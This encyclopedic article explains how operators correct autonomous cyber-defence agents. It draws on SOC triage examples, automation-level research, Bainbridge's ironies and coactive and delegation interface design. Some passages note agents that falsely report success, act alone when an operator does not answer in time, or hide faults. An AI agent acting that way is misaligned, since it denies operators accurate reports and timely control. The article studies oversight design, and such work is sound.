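# Operator feedback in the design of interfaces for autonomous cyber agents

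## What autonomous cyber agents do and where an operator can correct them

An autonomous cyber agent is software that observes a computer system, chooses security actions and carries them out without a person directing each step. Some agents investigate alerts and write up what they find. Others can cut a machine off from the network, quarantine a file or restore a server from a clean copy. An agent's operator is the person who uses, supervises or corrects it. Operator feedback is any input from that person that changes what the agent does, now or later. The interface determines which corrections the operator can make, how long they last and how much work they take.

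The idea of autonomous cyber agents is older than current language models. At a NATO workshop in Prague in October 2017, researchers discussed partially autonomous agents that would patrol a friendly network and react to hostile software far faster than a person could, before it did major damage or destroyed the agents. Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018) reported the discussions in *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* and warned that such autonomy brings hard problems of trust and human control.

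### One alert, from arrival to closure

Much of the current work on these agents concerns the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and handles its security alerts. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) divides the SOC's work into detection, analysis and response. Detection tools raise alerts, which junior analysts, known as Tier 1, then triage. They decide whether each alert is a real attack, a false alarm or a case for further investigation, and pass the difficult ones up to Tier 2. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them.

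*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a real alert from the SOC of a large university, with identifying details removed. On 6 July 2026, at 14:01:15 UTC, a sensor detected a machine inside the university connecting to an address under trycloudflare.com. The connection was encrypted, but the destination's name is sent unencrypted when such a connection opens, and it matched a known pattern of four common words joined by hyphens. Addresses of this form belong to Cloudflare tunnels, which let people outside a network reach a machine inside it. Developers use tunnels to show their work to others, but at least one hacking group, BlueAlpha, has used them to send commands to machines it has broken into. The sender of the alert could not establish the cause and asked the SOC to check.

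An analyst who investigates this alert by hand first checks outside reputation services for reports that the external address is malicious, then searches the SOC's central log system for the internal address that contacted it at that time. A third tool matches the internal address to a hardware address and a machine name, and a fourth identifies the machine's owner. Each query needs the answer to the one before, so analysts spend much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to the next. The analyst then judges whether the alert is benign, which takes a small part of the time, writes a report with screenshots as evidence, and closes the ticket or escalates it. Students at this university run their own devices, and it is not unusual for one to set up a tunnel, so analysts have often closed alerts with this signature as benign.

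### Agents trained by reward and agents built on language models

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, it learns to favour actions that bring more reward in the long run. The learned rule for choosing an action in each situation is called a policy. It is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to every available action.

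Learning this way takes a very large number of mistakes, so researchers train the agents in simulators. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, use one called CAGE 2, a model of a company network with 13 machines in three zones. An attacker starts among the users' machines and tries to reach an operational server. The defender sees four bits of information about each machine and has six types of action: do nothing, monitor, analyse, remove malicious software, restore a machine, or set up a decoy. Counting the possible targets, that makes 145 different actions. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, give the standard reward for each step as

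$$r = -0.1(h-1) - s - B - 10I$$

where $h$ is the number of ordinary machines the attacker holds, $s$ the number of servers, $B$ is 1 if the defender restores a machine, and $I$ is 1 if the attacker disrupts a machine. Suppose the attacker holds three ordinary machines and one server, and the defender restores the server. The step scores −0.2 − 1 − 1 = −2.2. The restoration costs a point because it takes the server out of service for a moment, but if it succeeds it saves a point on every later step. Nobody writes that trade-off into the agent as a rule; it has to come out of training.

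These defenders are still research systems. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, know of none in production that learned its response policy through reinforcement learning. Production networks do already run playbooks, which are fixed scripts that isolate a machine or reinstall its software without human approval when a particular signature is detected.

The other main kind of agent puts a language model in charge of security tools. The model works out what information it needs, calls a tool, reads the result, revises its plan and repeats the process. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) describes a small version. It starts from the alert and a summary of the network logs. The model then chooses up to four ready-made database queries, may write one of its own, and picks keywords for a text search. A second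 call to the model summarises the results, and a third gives one of four verdicts: malicious, benign, uncertain, or in need of further investigation. If the case needs further investigation, the system repeats the process once and then stops. The same models judged alerts considerably more accurately with this procedure than without it.

Errors in a loop of this sort can also compound. *The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity* (Vinay, 2025) describes how a mistaken early hypothesis leads to a poor query, whose results reinforce the mistake, while the agent's reasoning becomes increasingly fixed on it. This gives operators a reason to want to see the agent's steps as well as its verdict.

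The two kinds of agent overlap. According to the survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), one agent built purely on a language model matched the strongest reinforcement-learning entry in CAGE 2 without retraining, and several research groups have combined the two methods. The difference still matters for feedback. An operator can tell a language model in a sentence what it got wrong. A CAGE-type policy doesn't accept text, so the operator has to override its action, adjust a setting around it or change its training.

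### Reading and acting

An agent's safety depends more on what its tools allow it to do than on how its makers built it. The university's agent, which Banstola and colleagues call the Companion, makes the same lookups as an analyst and drafts the same kind of report, but all its tools are read-only. It can query a log or retrieve a ticket but cannot close the ticket, disable an account or act on a machine, so a run that goes wrong wastes only that investigation.

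A read-only agent can still cause harm, because an analyst who believes its wrong verdict may dismiss a real attack. Such over-reliance is a central concern in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study with 25 SOC practitioners. The analyst can still catch a read-only agent's error before it affects the network, but an agent that can act may take a working server offline by mistake. Some designs therefore separate actions by risk. The prototype in *AgentSOC* (2026) ranks the ways of containing an attack by their likely effect on the business and sends the high-risk ones to a person for approval.

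### Four things that feedback can change

The table sorts operator feedback by what it changes. Its categories are not an established taxonomy, and some systems fall between rows.

| What the feedback changes | Typical input | How long the change lasts | Whom or what it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current action or run | Approve, veto, redirect | Until the case closes | The case at hand |
| Standing instructions or stored memory | A written rule or saved lesson | Until someone edits or deletes it | One operator, or all who share the text |
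| The trained model | Labels, preferences, rewards | Until further training changes it | Everyone who uses that model |
| The agent's authority to act alone | A permission setting | Until someone changes the setting | Every later case the setting covers |

While the Companion is investigating the tunnel alert, or after it has delivered a draft, the analyst can send a message asking for the raw traffic data or a search over a longer period. One analyst at the university dictated the conclusion instead, writing "change the report to block trycloudflare". Such a message affects only the current investigation, and the Companion starts on the next tunnel alert with the same instructions as before. For agents that can take action, the equivalent control is a button. Microsoft's *View and manage actions in the Action center* explains how an analyst can reject an action that is waiting for approval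 or reverse a completed one, such as the isolation of a device that turned out to be no threat.

A correction to a running agent also has to arrive when the agent can accept it. In CAGE 4, a later simulator with several defending agents, Rice and colleagues found that the software discards any order sent to an agent that is still busy with its previous action. It gives no error message, so a human supervisor would have no way of knowing that the order was lost. They supervised two trained defenders with a scripted rule in place of a person. Holding each order until the agent was free improved scores by 25.3 and 27.6 points per episode, on totals of roughly −190 and −135. About half of the first gain and three quarters of the second came from avoiding the simulator's penalty for discarded restore orders, and the rest came from better-timed intervention.

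Correcting each run is a waste of effort if the same false alarm keeps coming back. The Companion rated 15 alerts with the tunnel signature as uncertain, and analysts closed all 15 as benign. It lacked the fact that tunnels are common on this network, which none of its tools could supply. An analyst could add that fact to the system prompt, the standing written instructions that a language model receives before each task. The addition might be a rule to treat a tunnel from a student's own device as benign if nothing else looks wrong, and to escalate one from a university server. The Companion's interface lets analysts keep personal versions of the prompt. A rule in a personal version would apply only to investigations run under that version, while a rule in the shared default would apply to every colleague who has not written their own. The model itself does not change, and an analyst can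 remove the rule by deleting it from the prompt.

Operator feedback can also be used to train the model. The 15 closed tickets could serve as labelled examples, each pairing an alert with the verdict "benign", and training on them would adjust the model's internal numbers. An operator could instead mark the better of two draft reports, and the model would be trained on that preference. Either way, the lesson reaches everyone who uses the retrained model, and nobody can delete it later as they could a line of text. Training also carries over any mistakes the analysts made. Banstola and colleagues caution that closing verdicts are sometimes judgement calls rather than ground truth.

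The natural way to correct a reinforcement-learning agent is to change its reward. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) describes asking a language model to make a simulated defender "more proactive"; the model returned a new table of rewards for the defender to learn from. Rewards are an imprecise way to express what an operator wants, though. Bates and colleagues compared elaborate rewards, with a penalty for each action, against very simple ones, such as a point for every step on which the attacker controls no machine. Simple rewards could produce better defenders that also used disruptive actions sparingly, even without a penalty for them, provided that the reward matched the real goal and the agent received it often enough in training. So if the agent on the university network kept restoring students' laptops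 because of harmless tunnels, a larger penalty for restoring might not be the best remedy, even though it is the obvious one.

Mujtaba and colleagues offer a method that sits between standing instructions and retraining. They leave the trained policy alone and mix its probabilities, at the moment of decision, with those of a second policy that favours the operator's priorities:

$$\pi = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{RL}} + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{align}}$$

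Suppose the trained policy gives "restore this server" a probability of 0.6, and a policy that prioritizes uninterrupted service gives it 0.2. The agent behaves as trained when $\alpha$, the weight on the second policy, is 0, and restores the server with probability 0.4 when $\alpha$ is 0.5. In the adaptive version, the software switches between the two policies during the attack. The method worked in simulated networks of 16 to 61 machines, while building the same priorities into the training reward failed on the larger networks.

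The remaining kind of feedback changes what the agent may do about its judgements without changing the judgements themselves. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes the options available in 2024 in Defender for Endpoint, a product that protects individual machines. A security team can set a different level for each group of devices. Under full automation, the software acts on whatever it judges malicious. Under semi-automation, some or all actions wait for approval, depending on which folder the file is in, and an action that nobody approves within seven days counts as rejected. With no automation, the investigation does not run. For the tunnel alert, a comparable setting might let an agent isolate a student's laptop by itself but require it to ask before isolating a server, even if its verdict on the tunnel were the same.

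Three terms describe the person's role under such a setting. With a human in the loop, the agent prepares to isolate the laptop but cannot do so until someone approves. With a human on the loop, it isolates the laptop by itself while an analyst watches and can intervene. Under full autonomy, it acts within its remit without anyone approving or watching in real time, though someone may read the record afterwards. Mohsin and colleagues connect these roles to five levels of automation, from manual work to full autonomy, and vary the level with the complexity and risk of the task. The terms fit single actions better than whole products, because one agent may search logs unwatched and still need permission to disconnect a machine. Microsoft's "full automation" can mean a human on the loop or full autonomy, depending on whether anyone is watching.

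### Measuring whether a correction helped

The effect of a correction on triage can be measured by precision, the share of flagged alerts that are real attacks, and recall, the share of real attacks that the agent flags. Suppose 20 of 1,000 alerts are real attacks, and the agent flags 50 alerts, of which 16 are real. Its precision is 16/50, or 32%, and its recall is 16/20, or 80%. Accuracy would be misleading here because an agent that called every alert benign would be right 98% of the time but catch no attacks.

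Now the SOC adds the rule about students' tunnels. Suppose 20 of the 50 flagged alerts were such tunnels, and an attacker was behind one of them. The agent now flags 30 alerts, 15 of them real, so precision rises to 50% and recall falls to 75%. The analysts notice that 19 false alarms are gone from their queue, but nobody will see the missed attack unless someone rechecks a sample of the closed tickets or the damage comes to light.

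## What supervising automation does to people

Operators can correct an agent only if they notice that it is wrong and still know how to do the job themselves. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined both abilities for decades, mostly in pilots and people who run power stations and chemical plants.

### Levels and stages of automation

In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels of automation while studying remotely operated undersea equipment. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, published the version below, which covers decisions and actions.

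| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
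| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses what happens when the operator doesn't respond. Suppose an agent proposes to isolate a laptop while the analyst is busy with another case. At level 5 the laptop stays connected, and at level 6 the agent isolates it when the time to respond runs out. Microsoft's semi-automation is at level 5, because an action lapses if nobody approves it. Levels up to 5 keep a human in the loop. At levels 6 and 7 the human is on the loop, provided that someone is watching.

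One level rarely describes a whole system, so Parasuraman and colleagues also split a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level. For an agent that isolates a computer, they are:

1. Information acquisition: the agent collects the alert, the network logs and the name of the computer's owner.
2. Information analysis: it works out whether an attacker controls the computer.
3. Decision and action selection: it chooses isolation over the alternatives, such as blocking one address or waiting for more evidence.
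4. Action implementation: it sends the command that cuts the computer off.

The university's Companion automates most of the first two stages and has no tools for the fourth. Another SOC might automate the first two stages and the fourth, so that the analyst makes only the choice at the third stage and a single click carries it out.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a job can make the human part of it harder. She wrote chiefly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft, and based her arguments on other people's studies rather than an experiment of her own.

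Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to remove them. That designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody has planned any support for. In a SOC, the equivalent would be an agent that closes the routine alerts and passes on the ones it cannot interpret.

Those tasks require skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge warned that an expert who has spent a long time watching automatic controls may have become a novice again. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual then.

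Knowledge also fades, because people most easily remember what they use often. Operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching can't replace that experience. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. If Tier 2 analysts learn their trade by doing Tier 1 work, a SOC that gives Tier 1 to an agent faces the same problem.

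Studies of pilots support her claim that skills decline, but they disagree about which ones. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) describes a study of 110 professional pilots in which instructors' ratings linked the use of automation to weaker manual flying. In another study, 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator had kept their manual control and instrument scanning but lost some cognitive skills. They navigated less well by radio beacon than with the flight computer, and were worse at recognising failures without the automation. The second study is more worrying for SOCs because nearly all their work is cognitive.

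Even skilled operators need to know what the process is doing when they take over. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over from a machine in an emergency doesn't have that time and must decide with very little information. An analyst who takes over the response to an attack after an agent has already isolated three computers and blocked several addresses would be in a similar position.

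Watching a machine and calling for help when it goes wrong is hard to do for long. In vigilance experiments, even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happened on it. Plants therefore use automatic alarms, but someone must then notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

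Bainbridge considered another difficulty more serious. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, and then asks a person to check those decisions. If the computer weighs more factors than the operator can, and faster, the operator cannot verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. The operator could follow the details only if the computer used methods a person can understand and worked at a person's speed, even if that made it less efficient.

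Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. A cyber agent that removes the same malicious program from a server every night without alerting the operator could likewise hide that an attacker still has a way in.

Her remedies take time and money. Operators could run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She advised against staging failures to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting the system. Training cannot cover faults that nobody has foreseen, so she recommended teaching general strategies. This led to her last irony, that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most investment in operator training.

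### Out of the loop

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They were interested in situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening in a system, understanding what it means and foreseeing what will happen next. Participants made decisions in a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that reasons from rules. There were five conditions:

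- In manual control, the person decided and acted without help.
- With decision support, the system made suggestions and the person decided and acted.
- Under what the study called consensual AI, the system decided and acted with the person's agreement.
- Under monitored AI, the system decided and acted unless the person vetoed it.
- Under full automation, the system did everything.

Then the expert system failed, and the participants had to carry on alone. Those with low situation awareness then took longer to make decisions. In Gawron's account, the percentage of correct responses was highest with manual control and lowest with full automation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing of information. Someone watching a program choose a route can follow along without looking at the map or comparing the alternatives, which they would have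 to do if they were choosing it themselves.

In a later experiment, Endsley and Kaber varied which parts of a control task the computer took over and had 30 people perform it (*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 1999). Participants benefited most when the computer carried out the chosen action, but only while the automation worked. When it failed, people who had been removed from that part of the task recovered less well. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a similar result. Participants in a simulated flying task responded faster to a monitoring task when the computer found the target and they controlled the weapon than when the computer did both.

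Whether these results form a pattern is the subject of a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that Onnasch led in 2014. She and three colleagues ranked the versions of the automation in each experiment from less to more, and ranked people's performance with them. They counted an automated system as "more" if it did more at a given stage or also took over later stages. They measured how far the two rankings agreed with a statistic called Kendall's tau. When there are no ties, it is

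$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs in which the more automated version scored higher on the measure in question and $D$ the number in which it scored lower. A value of 1 means that more automation always went with higher scores, −1 that it always went with lower ones, and 0 that there was no consistent relation. For performance and situation awareness a higher score is better. For workload it means a heavier load, so a negative tau there is a benefit.

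| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

So more automation tended to help people while it worked and leave them worse off when it stopped. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. These are average effects, and results varied considerably between experiments. Of the 11 experiments on situation awareness, four found no effect of automation and two found that more automation improved awareness.

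*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* explains that many researchers had expected a medium degree of automation to combine good routine performance with good performance after a breakdown. The meta-analysis found no such optimum, but performance after a breakdown seemed to drop sharply once automation selected actions as well as analysing information. In the six experiments that compared these two levels, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. This is some reason for an agent to explain what is happening on the network and leave the choice of response to an analyst, but it is little support for a general rule, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown.

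Letting operators choose the level of automation may not remove the trade-off either. In a study by Idaho National Laboratory, an American nuclear research centre, people working by hand did worse than the automation in normal conditions but better when it failed. Adaptable automation, which let the operator change the level during the task, did not combine the two advantages. Slides from NASA recommend making the automation more transparent so that operators keep their situation awareness. Onnasch's group found no effect of display design across their 18 experiments, but thought they had too few studies to rule one out.

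### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Skill and awareness help only if the operator questions the machine. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) defined misuse as relying on automation too much and disuse as neglecting it. Misuse can include poor monitoring or biased decisions. The best-known bias is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. It can lead an analyst to do nothing because the agent raised no concern, or to approve isolating a server even though the logs show that the suspicious traffic was a scheduled backup. A later experiment measured the bias in 167 security analysts.

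Disuse often begins with false alarms. After enough of them, operators ignore the alarm or turn it off, and then miss the real event. Parasuraman and Riley also held designers and managers partly responsible. They used the word "abuse" for introducing automation without considering its effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks are not automated. Such abuse encourages both misuse and disuse.

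*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each error. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the potential benefit.

Calibrated trust lies between these errors. It means relying on a machine as much as its reliability on the task warrants. An agent's average accuracy can mislead an analyst when accuracy varies by type of alert. Suppose an agent handles 100 alerts, of which 80 are suspicious emails and 20 are tunnels like the one at the university. It correctly judges 95% of the emails and 60% of the tunnels, or 88 alerts. An analyst who treats every verdict as 88% reliable will spend too much time rechecking emails and too little rechecking tunnels. To calibrate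 trust, the analyst needs to see the agent's record for each type of alert, and the SOC has to find out afterwards which verdicts were right.

### The dispute over levels

*Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) questions whether levels of automation help anyone design a system. One objection is that real automation does not fit a single scale. An aircraft's autopilot, automatic throttle and flight computer work in many combinations, and pilots could not say which combination was "higher". Several airlines wrote policies around fixed levels of automation and later dropped them. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone had found the levels useful, and nobody had.

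Parasuraman and colleagues partly answer this objection by replacing the single scale with four, one for each stage, but whole systems remain hard to compare. Onnasch's group could not rank a system that does more at an early stage against one that does more at a late stage, and none of their 18 experiments compared the two. Security teams face this choice between the Companion, which analyses a great deal but cannot act, and a fixed playbook, which analyses almost nothing and acts without approval.

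Levels also describe how a person and a machine divide the work, but not what each needs from the other. The Companion, for example, misjudged tunnels because it lacked a fact that the analysts knew, and the analysts needed its evidence to judge the alert quickly. An agent could also investigate entirely by itself and still let an analyst redirect it at any step, a property known as directability, but a single scale suggests that the person loses whatever control the machine gains. When Jamieson and Skraaning helped to plan highly automated nuclear plants, they found no useful guidance in research on levels for deciding whether operators should deal with one agent or many, or whether one crew member or the whole crew should talk to the automation. SOCs face a similar question when they decide whether an analyst's correction should stay private or reach the whole team.

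David Kaber, whose article prompted Jamieson and Skraaning's criticism, wanted to keep levels of automation and improve them. By their account, he argued that levels are convenient and the best thing human-factors researchers can offer designers, and that finer distinctions should make predictions based on them more accurate. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that researchers had been refining the idea for 65 years without getting reliable predictions from it.

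They also disputed the evidence. In 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis, the participants were students. In the other four, more automation improved routine performance once, worsened it once and made no difference twice. Only one of those four, with air traffic controllers, tested what happened after a breakdown, and the degree of automation had no effect there.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on professional operators in a full nuclear control-room simulator. Crews carried out procedures either by hand or with help from a computer system at one of three degrees of automation. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation coped no worse and scored higher on the study's measure of situation awareness.

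Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections:

- The valve had failed, but the system that was helping the crews had not.
- The awareness test asked which plant readings mattered, and not what the readings were at that moment.
- The operators' own ratings did show more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation.
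- There may have been too few crews to detect a difference.
- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off.

The point about the valve is the most important because the lumberjack effect concerns people whose automated help breaks down, and these crews still had theirs. Jamieson and Skraaning maintained their view in their reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). Wickens and colleagues had conceded that the meta-analysis contained few experiments with real operators and that its relevance to complex workplaces remained an open question. The trade-off is therefore well supported for students doing laboratory tasks but unproven for experts.

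### From control rooms to alert queues

Bainbridge's arguments and the nuclear studies come from process control, the skill-loss studies from aviation, and most of the meta-analysis from laboratories. None of this research concerned alert triage, and how much of it applies to a SOC depends on several conditions.

One difference is how the automation fails. The meta-analysis measured how well people worked by hand after the automation had broken down completely. That would happen in a SOC if its agent went offline during an attack. More often, the agent will keep running and give a wrong verdict in a confidently worded report. The analyst then has no signal to take over, so the research on misuse and automation bias is a better guide.

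Time pressure also differs. A pilot may have seconds to regain control, but an analyst who reviews a read-only agent's draft can usually reopen the logs and work out what happened. Bainbridge's point about taking over with too little information applies mainly to agents that act during a live attack.

The vigilance experiments also don't apply directly to a queue of several thousand alerts a day, because they used displays on which almost nothing happened. But if an agent triages the queue well and the analyst only checks its verdicts, errors may become rare enough for the analyst's attention to lapse.

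Automation can erode skills only if the manual work it replaces helped people learn or keep them. Plant operators see the effect of an adjustment soon after making it, whereas an analyst who wrongly closes an alert may never find out. Where analysts get no feedback on their verdicts, manual triage may preserve less skill than Bainbridge's argument suggests. To maintain their skills, a SOC would have to give them cases with known answers as well as time for manual work.

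Finally, unlike a faulty valve, an attacker can adapt to the people watching. An attacker who learns which alerts an agent dismisses can make an attack produce similar alerts, so an analyst who relies on the agent's past record may trust it too much.

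## How to design a machine that a person can direct

Research on human-machine teaming covers what a person and a machine need from each other when they work together. A designer can use it to decide which displays and controls an interface needs, including the ones an operator uses to correct an agent.

### Ten requirements for a team player

In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) asked designers to ensure from the start that users can see what an automated agent is doing and will do next, and can redirect it smoothly when they see a need.

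*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) extended the list by looking at how people coordinate. People who work together agree, often without saying so, to pursue shared goals and to warn the others if they drop out. They can predict and redirect one another's actions, and they maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share. At an army exercise, the researchers watched a brigade commander call one of his staff about a change on the shared display because he couldn't tell from the display whether that person had noticed it.

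Klein and colleagues turned these observations into ten challenges. To be a team player, an agent should:

1. accept the joint goals and its own role, and signal when it cannot carry on;
2. model what the other participants intend and whether they are in difficulty;
3. be predictable, and be able to predict others;
4. accept direction;
5. make its status and intentions obvious;
6. interpret the signals that others give of theirs;
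7. negotiate goals when the situation changes;
8. treat its plans as provisional and open to revision;
9. help to direct attention to what matters without flooding people with messages;
10. help to keep down the time and effort that coordination takes.

For the fourth challenge, they recommended explicit rules that limit what an agent may do by itself. People could change these rules at any time, without altering the agent's code, to match their judgement of how competent the agent is in a given situation.

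Predictability is harder to reconcile with operator feedback. Klein and colleagues warned that the more a system adapts to its operator, the less predictable it may become, and the less willing the operator may be to adapt to it. If an agent changes after every correction, the analyst who made the corrections may still know what to expect, but a colleague on the next shift will not unless the interface shows what has changed.

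### Deriving the interface from who needs whom

The ten challenges do not tell a programmer what to build. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, offered a method for getting from teamwork to specific controls. They organised it around three properties:

- Observability means that each party makes the relevant parts of its status, and of what it knows about the task, visible to the other.
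- Predictability means that each acts in a way the other can rely on when planning.
- Directability means that each can influence what the other does, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

The designer first breaks the task into steps and lists the knowledge, skills and resources that each step requires. For each step, the designer rates how well one party, the person or the machine, could do it alone and how the other could help. That help is required if the first party cannot do the step without it, and optional if it only makes the work faster or more reliable. The designer chooses which of these relationships to support and writes down what each party must be able to see, predict and change for them to work. After building a control, the designer checks whether it has damaged any of the other relationships.

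The table applies the first part of the method to a cyber agent that suspects an attacker has taken over a company's payroll server. The ratings are illustrative.

| Step | The agent alone | What the analyst can add | The analyst's help is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an attacker controls the server | Can do it, but makes mistakes | Local knowledge, such as the time of the nightly backup | Optional |
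| Work out what will stop if the server goes offline | Sees which machines connect to it, but not that salaries are due tonight | Knowledge of what the business needs | Required |
| Choose what to cut off, and when | Can propose a response, but may choose badly | Alternatives that do less damage | Optional |
| Send the command | Reliable | Nothing useful | Not needed |
| Check that the isolation worked | Sees traffic stop, but may miss a second way in | A check with another tool | Optional |
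| Reconnect the server | Can send the command, but cannot judge whether the server is safe | A decision that it is safe | Required |

The first two steps determine most of what the analyst must see. The display has to show the evidence for an attack, any evidence against it, and the machines and services that have recently used the server. For the fifth step, it should show the state of the connection from a source other than the agent, because the agent may wrongly report success.

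The analyst must also be able to foresee which connections the agent will close, when and for how long. It is just as important to foresee what the agent will do if nobody answers its request for help, because asking makes the agent depend on someone being available. Johnson and colleagues discuss an earlier robot that sent its operator a picture of an obstacle and asked whether it could drive through. If the operator took too long to answer, the robot decided for itself. That may be acceptable when the obstacle is a pile of rocks, but the designer of a cyber agent has to decide whether the agent may do the same when it could cut off the payroll system.

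Approve and reject buttons give the analyst too little control here. If the analyst approves isolating the server, nobody gets paid tonight, and if the analyst rejects it, the attacker keeps control of the server. The analyst needs to be able to edit the proposal, for instance to block the attacker's address now and isolate the server after the payments have gone out. The analyst also needs an undo control, since the agent's verdict may be wrong.

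To make the correction last, a designer can have the agent store the fact that this server runs payroll. The agent cannot tell when that will stop being true, so the analyst must be able to see and delete the stored fact.

Johnson and colleagues used their method in a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. In one task, the robot had to pick up a hose and attach it to a tap. The team tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful sequence of movements and playing it back. This often failed, because the robot couldn't detect whether it was holding the hose and the script gave the operator no chance to check. When the script ran one step at a time, with a preview, the operator could see a failure coming but couldn't fix it. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip any step.

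Over five runs of the hose task, the team used 50 scripts, and half of them needed intervention. Eight still failed, but the operator recovered each time. The operator could also still move the arm one joint at a time. This method was tedious and accounted for only 1% of arm commands, but three of the five runs would have failed without it. The equivalent for a cyber agent would be to leave the analyst a direct way to reconnect a server, even if the analyst normally does so through the agent.

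The team came first of 26, with 52 points out of 60, against 39 for the runner-up. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the method, since the team's skill or the quality of the robot's walking software could also explain the win.

### Calling a plan and setting its limits

Approving actions one at a time is slow when an attack requires many of them. *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) proposed delegation interfaces, which work like a sports team's playbook. The operator calls a named plan, or play, and the agent works out the details. The operator can leave almost everything to the agent or specify goals, methods and limits in as much detail as time allows. The operator and agent need a shared model of how the task divides into smaller tasks, so that a play's name means the same thing to both. The paper described a prototype for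 planning the missions of uncrewed aircraft.

The playbooks that SOCs already use are usually fixed scripts, whereas an analyst can adjust the plays in a delegation interface. Such an interface might offer a play called "contain", which isolates a server, blocks the outside addresses it has contacted and suspends any account that has recently logged in to it. An analyst could call the play and add that the agent must leave payroll alone until 6 p.m., isolate no more than three machines and ask before suspending an administrator.

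Suppose the attack reaches six machines and an analyst needs two minutes to consider each one. Approving each isolation separately takes 12 minutes, and the last machine stays exposed for most of that time. Setting limits for the whole operation might take four minutes, and then the agent can act on each machine at once. But the analyst can't check the evidence on each machine before the agent acts, and a badly chosen limit affects all six. Delegation therefore suits responses that a team has rehearsed and can reverse, and separate approval is better for actions that are rare or hard to undo.

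*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) tested a simple version of the idea in three experiments. Participants supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against an equal number of opponents. They called plays, steered the robots by hand, or could do both. The results gave initial support to delegation, though the game was far simpler than a company network.

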